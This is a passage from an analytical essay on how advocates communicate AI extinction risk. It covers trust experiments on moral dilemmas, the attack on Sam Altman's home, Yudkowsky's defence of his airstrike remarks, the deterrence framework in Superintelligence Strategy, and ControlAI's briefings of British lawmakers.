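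Sacks may not have misread the essay, since Clark did want new obligations for AI companies and said so. The quarrel was also older than the essay. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, wrote that the frustration had been building for months, and The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traced the accusation to the company's position on American AI legislation. Sacks added a claim about Clark's motive. Clark's employer is a good reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false. It's also unclear how Anthropic would profit from having to publish its own failures, unless the same rules would burden start-ups more. Clark had questioned motives too, writing that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool.

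Anthropic responded partly by stressing its agreement with the administration. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted the claims and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Both men seem to have thought that more caveats about AI wouldn't satisfy the White House.

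The exchange suggests that a hostile and well-informed listener can ignore every caveat in a text. But Clark hadn't ranked two catastrophes, and Sacks accused him of spreading fear for profit, not of wanting the outcomes he feared. The exchange is therefore only indirect evidence about the endorsement reading.

### Experiments on sacrificing one to save five

Psychologists have studied a question related to Ngo's, which is what people infer about someone's character from their judgement about killing one person to save others. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, used the dilemma in which a man can stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Participants, all Americans recruited online, learned what another person had supposedly said. One speaker would push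 the stranger, because "it is better to save five lives rather than one", and the other wouldn't, because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences".

Participants then played a trust game. They could send some of their money to the speaker, the experimenters would multiply it, and the speaker could choose how much to return. In a hypothetical version, 219 participants sent 63 percent of their money to the speaker who refused to push and 40 percent to the one who would push. When 144 people played for real money and each dealt with only one speaker, the figures were 59 and 40 percent. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one later attempt to repeat the finding, which succeeded.

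This differs slightly from the endorsement reading because both speakers had said whether to push, so nobody had to guess what they supported. Their reasons are still informative, because the trusted speaker acknowledged that killing might have good consequences but rejected it anyway, which is roughly the combination Ngo recommends.

In another version, the man can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead of five. The speaker who favoured the sacrifice gave the same reason about five lives and one, but this time lost nothing in the trust game. In a comparison of the two dilemmas with 740 participants, 70 percent of those who read about the footbridge preferred to partner with the speaker who refused the sacrifice, while 64 percent of those who read about the side track preferred the one who would divert the trolley. Listeners evidently objected to using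 a person's body as a tool, not to weighing five deaths against one.

Everett and colleagues also came close to testing caveats. They told 292 people that the speaker had found the decision either very easy or very difficult. Speakers who would push got moral ratings about half a standard deviation higher if they had found it difficult. But the difference between how much money participants sent to speakers who would push and to those who wouldn't didn't detectably change. So showing reluctance may soften what people say about you without making them rely on you more. Reluctance is weaker than the disclaimer Ngo has in mind, though, because the speaker still wants to push.

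Some of the distrust seems to be simple disagreement. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, analysed 930 people who played trust games after reading about a gas leak in a military hospital. Those who favoured sacrificing one soldier to protect several patients gave 2.7 more credits out of ten to partners who agreed than to partners who didn't. Those who opposed the sacrifice gave about 1.5 fewer to partners who favoured it than to partners who opposed it. The details of the dilemma, such as whether the gas was lethal, mattered far less. This supports the commenters who attributed the reaction to Yudkowsky to disagreement. In the footbridge experiments, however, the minority who would have pushed the stranger themselves mostly didn't favour the speaker who agreed with them, so agreement doesn't explain everything.

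The evidence closest to a policy debate comes from an experiment during the pandemic. In late 2020, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues showed people in 22 countries short statements by leaders on questions such as who should get scarce ventilators (*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, 2021). On a seven-point scale, 17,591 people gave an average trust rating of 3.35 to leaders who would sacrifice some people's interests for the greater good and 4.95 to leaders who wouldn't, after adjusting for the participant's own view of the policy. But leaders who wanted to send medicine and equipment wherever they would do most good, even abroad, scored higher than those who put their own citizens first (4.51 to 3.98), so people evidently don't distrust everyone who reasons about consequences. The researchers suggested that leaders think carefully before commenting on dilemmas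 that policy can't resolve, because they may lose trust they need for other advice.

That advice applies better to a magazine essay than to a closed meeting of officials. The participants were members of the public judging strangers from a sentence or two, whereas officials often know a speaker's record and employer. Officials may also want different qualities in an adviser. In *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, people associated refusing a sacrifice with warmth and accepting one with competence, and a defence ministry might prefer competence. The inference about trust can also be wrong. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, people who rejected the sacrifice were no more trustworthy in the trust game than those who accepted it.

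Research on explaining bad behaviour is indirectly relevant to Ngo's question, because people who explain a crime often have to add that they aren't excusing it. *Self-serving beliefs about science* reviews research in which scientific explanations that weaken belief in free will lead people to blame wrongdoers less and want less punishment. Listeners therefore have some reason to worry that an explanation will work as an excuse. But these findings are about blame for the wrongdoer, not about whether listeners think the person explaining approves of the wrong.

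A direct test of Ngo's claim would use a speaker who says only that five deaths are worse than one, and ask listeners whether this person would push the stranger. Half the listeners could be told that the remark came from a philosophy seminar and half that it came from a council meeting. Each version could be tested with and without the added sentence "but pushing him would be wrong". Ngo and Davis should both expect more listeners to say yes to the council meeting version, and the added sentence to remove most of the difference between the settings. If people lose track of qualifications, the sentence should help little in either setting. If they are judging the speaker, it should matter more who made the remark.

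## Whether to adapt the message or speak plainly

Suppose a British manager tells an American employee that her report is "quite good". In Britain this often means passable, while in America it means very good. A manager who knows this and says it anyway has misled her, although the sentence is true in British English. The case for adapting your words to your audience applies the same reasoning to whole arguments. One commenter on *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* wrote that people on LessWrong set a high bar for honesty, but that their usual language conveys different information elsewhere and may be "de facto less honest" there. On this view, a writer misinforms TIME's readers about his views if he can foresee that they will take a sentence as a wish for nuclear war and publishes it unchanged.

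Another commenter recommended working out complicated ideas in places where people can follow them, and taking much simpler versions to the public. The mistake, in this commenter's view, is to shout sentences "a very small edit distance from crazy claims" into a noisy room. (Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one piece of text into another.)

The case against adapting the message is that it makes your motives harder to check. If an adviser who is mainly afraid of human extinction tells a Labour MP that AI threatens jobs and a Conservative MP that it threatens national security, he may believe both claims, but MPs who compare notes will wonder what he really wants. Leticia García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, has a rule: "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat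 from AI* (2026), she warns that if you change your message to please a party, the inconsistency will become obvious and you will lose the trust of the person you wanted to please.

Adapting the message and speaking plainly conflict less than they seem to, because you can make the same claims to everyone in different words. A doctor might say "metastatic" to a colleague and "the cancer has spread" to a patient, and neither would feel deceived if they overheard the other conversation. Adding a caveat doesn't make a claim less blunt either. "AI will probably kill everyone, and it would be wrong to attack the people building it" states the danger as bluntly as it would without the second clause.

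The adviser's problem is that he left out extinction, and Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about omissions like this. Ngo thinks you may drop a statement if saying it properly would take too much work. Yudkowsky thinks the audience needs some of the statements people most want to drop.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026, after an attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the authorities, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the home early on 10 April, setting a gate on fire, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. He allegedly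 wrote in it that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example".

Some people in the White House and Silicon Valley blamed the attack on those who warn of extinction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should take a serious look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Garry Tan called the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology" and described the suspect as a member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI said the man had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence.

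The warnings may well have influenced him, since he allegedly wrote about extinction. But Krishnan and Tan were blaming a whole body of opinion, which AI executives share, not the wording of any one sentence. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Mental illness may also have played a part, since new details about the suspect's mental health emerged at a court hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). And people can get angry about AI without fearing extinction. Days before the attack on Altman, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a new data centre. The councillor said he found a note under his doormat that read "No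 data centers".

Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but told the reporters that people can misinterpret arguments about such high stakes "as justification for extreme action". This resembles the endorsement reading, except that a listener can conclude that violence is justified without believing that the speaker thinks so. A disclaimer about the speaker's own views may therefore not stop him.

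Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* on 13 April 2026, three days after the attack. Like Ngo, he separates lawful from unlawful force. He says people can predict and avoid lawful force. In a well-run country, for example, you know that nobody will shoot you if you pay your taxes. He also argues that unlawful violence couldn't stop superintelligence, which isn't among Ngo's five reasons for restraint. If one company collapsed, its competitors would buy the chips it would have bought. If one researcher died before making a discovery, someone else would make a different one a few months later. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only delay extinction slightly. He thinks only a worldwide ban could work, and no individual can impose one.

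He relies on this argument partly because some readers wouldn't believe him if he said that his side has morals. They can judge whether violence would work without trusting him. But they can also disagree, and several commenters did. One pointed to the American revolutionaries, who took up arms and founded a country that became a superpower. Another objected to Yudkowsky's comparison with a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while Altman has some influence over AI and an attacker would probably be thinking of that. A third had reviewed the research on protests and was 80 percent confident that violent ones don't work, but only 40 percent confident that they backfire.

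A moral objection to violence would survive even if violence worked, so a speaker who holds both objections should probably give both.

### Why Yudkowsky spelled out the airstrikes

In the same essay, Yudkowsky defends what he wrote about airstrikes in TIME. The magazine gave him only one day to write the piece, but he thought he had worded this part quite carefully. He argues that even out of context, the phrase "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" shows that he meant states enforcing a ban, not a man with a truck bomb. Some opponents misquoted him as calling for "bombing datacenters" or "nuking" them. When he complained, they told him he had pretty much said that. He replies that if the difference were unimportant, they wouldn't have bothered to lie about it.

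He is right that the misquotations leave out both the states and the ban, and no wording can stop people from misquoting you. But his defence covers the airstrike phrase and not the sentence about a nuclear exchange, which caused more trouble. VICE misdescribed that sentence even while printing it in full.

He gives three reasons for mentioning enforcement. First, some treaties exist only on paper, and he wanted readers to know that this treaty couldn't be one of them. Second, if he had left enforcement out, the same critics would have said he was too naive to realise that somebody might have to enforce his "pretty treaty". Third, he thinks soft wording between governments has helped to start wars. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read Britain's warnings himself, without professional diplomats to interpret them, and mistook their politeness for conciliation.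 He adds that a similar misunderstanding is thought to have led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990.

The point about critics is good under contextualizing norms, where people guess at what a writer leaves unsaid. The historical cases are less relevant to a magazine essay. In both, governments needed to convince one particular ruler that they would fight. That's a strong reason for a treaty and the diplomats who defend it to be explicit, but TIME's readers were judging a proposal, and nobody was trying to deter them. Yudkowsky could answer that he was telling readers what the diplomats ought to say. In that case, writing out the warning itself would have helped.

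Yudkowsky does this in the 2026 essay, where he imagines that North Korea, which is believed to have around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He says diplomats should tell its government that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that they will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons but thinks the fear of this shouldn't stop the strike. He also calls the taboo against using nuclear weapons first one of the great triumphs of the period since 1945. The passage is as blunt as anything in TIME, but it should satisfy Ngo because it is much harder to misread. Yudkowsky specifies who would attack, with what weapons, and who might respond with nuclear weapons.

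Yudkowsky had given another reason in 2023, when he answered critics on Twitter. He cited George Orwell's complaint that people use vague euphemisms to win support for brutal policies without having to justify the harm. Yudkowsky said he was frank about force so that honest opponents could argue that his treaty wasn't worth it. This is probably the best objection to Ngo's permission to leave things out, because an audience can't judge a policy that might require airstrikes unless it has heard about them.

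In the same replies he conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary to strike a country that hadn't signed. He cited Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent.

### Airstrikes in the language of deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, also discusses attacks on data centres. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects. The rivals might begin with spying and cyberattacks, then move to physical strikes on data centres if those failed. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the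 Cold War idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive the retaliation. They think the threat of sabotage can keep the peace if governments understand in advance which actions would lead to which responses.

In an online discussion of the paper, someone who works on policy in Washington praised it for saying openly that states might use missiles. They were puzzled that people in AI policy seemed to rule out force without thinking about it, although national security officials had already called physical attacks an acceptable response to some cyberattacks. Another participant attributed this to a fear of gaffes. They said many people in AI policy would agree, if pressed, that force is sometimes appropriate, but see no reason to risk saying so and think less of anyone who does, so hardly anyone brings it up. The policy worker still didn't see what the gaffe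 was, and said that in Washington it would be a gaffe to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out military force against it.

If that is right, people have been hiding a view that their audience already accepts. The other participant thought they had seen opponents make fun of Yudkowsky and assumed this would keep happening. Some had told this participant that Yudkowsky's remarks about force were among the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, and pointed to Twitter threads as proof. Twitter threads are poor evidence of what a defence official would think, and one person's impression of Washington is only slightly better, though it fits Ngo's observation that people can advocate force between states without breaking a taboo.

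Comparing Yudkowsky's text with the one by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can't show how much the wording mattered, or whether he should have written more like them, because too much else differs. Officials would take a call from Schmidt whatever he wrote, while few of them had heard of Yudkowsky in 2023. Two years of rapid progress in AI had also made the subject less strange by the time the later text appeared. The most important difference is in the proposals. Yudkowsky wants to stop large training runs everywhere, including in countries that never agreed to stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe rival states holding each other back while AI development continues, so someone could accept their plan and reject his regardless of the wording.

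A third participant made a similar point about content. Yudkowsky was proposing to strike first, not to retaliate for a cyberattack. He had no escalation ladder (an ordered list of responses from mild to severe) and didn't explain how countries would reach an agreement or detect violations. A neutral official would have wanted these details, and more tactful language wouldn't have supplied them.

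This participant still thought it was fine that Yudkowsky had written the essay. In 2023 they had worried that the essay would make everyone concerned about AI safety look bad, but by 2025 so many different people were voicing concern that each could say they disagreed with him.

### What lawmakers signed

Nate Soares, who leads Yudkowsky's institute, thinks people in AI policy hold back far too much. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) he urges them to say what they believe "loudly and often". He argues that people are very good at picking up social cues, so they tend to treat the idea of extinction as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. According to one reader's summary, he also suspects that people mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for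 evidence that listeners would react badly.

Readers disagreed about how common this is. One doubted the effect was big and knew nobody who spoke timidly to elected officials for this kind of reason. Another found that very implausible. A third agreed that confidence helps, but thought it was a mistake to act as if your beliefs are obvious when your audience doesn't find them obvious. Soares's advice doesn't conflict with Ngo's, since you can add a disclaimer about violence without sounding embarrassed. Soares thinks of listeners much as a contextualizer does, as people who judge a claim partly by how the speaker seems to feel about it.

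ControlAI has the most detailed record of what happens when someone tells lawmakers about extinction. It asks British parliamentarians to support a public statement that mentions "the risk of extinction from AI". García Martínez and her colleagues first showed the statement to a number of MPs and staffers, who all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she reports that one in three of the lawmakers she met between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 supported the campaign. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, and the campaign had over 100 supporters. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), lgonza and a co-writer count 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. They estimate that about 48.5 percent of the politicians who met ControlAI, and hadn't already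 supported the campaign, went on to support it.

So the prediction was wrong, which matters to anyone who has softened a message because of similar advice. But ControlAI didn't offer some parliamentarians a milder statement for comparison, so nobody knows whether the word "extinction" attracted supporters, put some off or made no difference. The people who agreed to a meeting were probably also more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation.

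lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI won the support of 125 in sixteen months, or about 94 a year. That is impressive for a group that started with no contacts in Parliament, but the campaigns differ in subject, method and what they asked people to sign. The writers also disclose that they belong to a community that some of ControlAI's staff founded and that works with ControlAI.

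If the statement stayed the same, the rise from a third to nearly a half suggests that something besides its wording matters. García Martínez offers several explanations. Once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, they began introducing her to colleagues, who found it easier to join people they trusted. Sexualised deepfakes had also made the harms of AI harder to ignore, and the technology was visibly advancing. The mood was changing in Washington too. A congressional roundtable in April 2026 "took a turn toward the existential", according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Later that year, Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, as IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* noted.

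ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* describes its approach as informing lawmakers "without mincing words", but ControlAI worded the statement with some care. The first sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, rather than asserting that AI might cause extinction, so it is true whatever the signatory thinks of the risk. García Martínez makes the case the same way in meetings. She says that if she simply tells an MP that AI poses an extinction risk, the MP asks "How so?", and she lacks the standing to answer convincingly. If she hands over the experts' own statement, the MP reads down the list of signatories and sometimes remarks that even Bill Gates is on it.

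The rest of the statement praises specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. It doesn't mention a ban or its enforcement, although ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence. García Martínez writes that she and her colleagues addressed prohibition more directly as parliamentarians came to understand the problem. A commenter on Ngo's essay had suggested much the same order in 2023, which was to agree on the facts before discussing solutions.

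This approach is blunt about the danger but quite tactful about the remedy. It passes García Martínez's test as long as ControlAI tells anyone who asks that it wants a ban. By December 2025, some MPs were publicly calling for a ban. But the approach gives little support to Yudkowsky's decision to include airstrikes in his first appeal to the public, because the parliamentarians who signed weren't endorsing anything like that.

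ControlAI could test the effect of the word "extinction" by showing half of the next hundred parliamentarians a version of its message that warns only of threats to national security. García Martínez might be reluctant, since she says she would need a large body of evidence before reconsidering a message she cares about deeply, but an experiment like this is one of the few ways to get that evidence.
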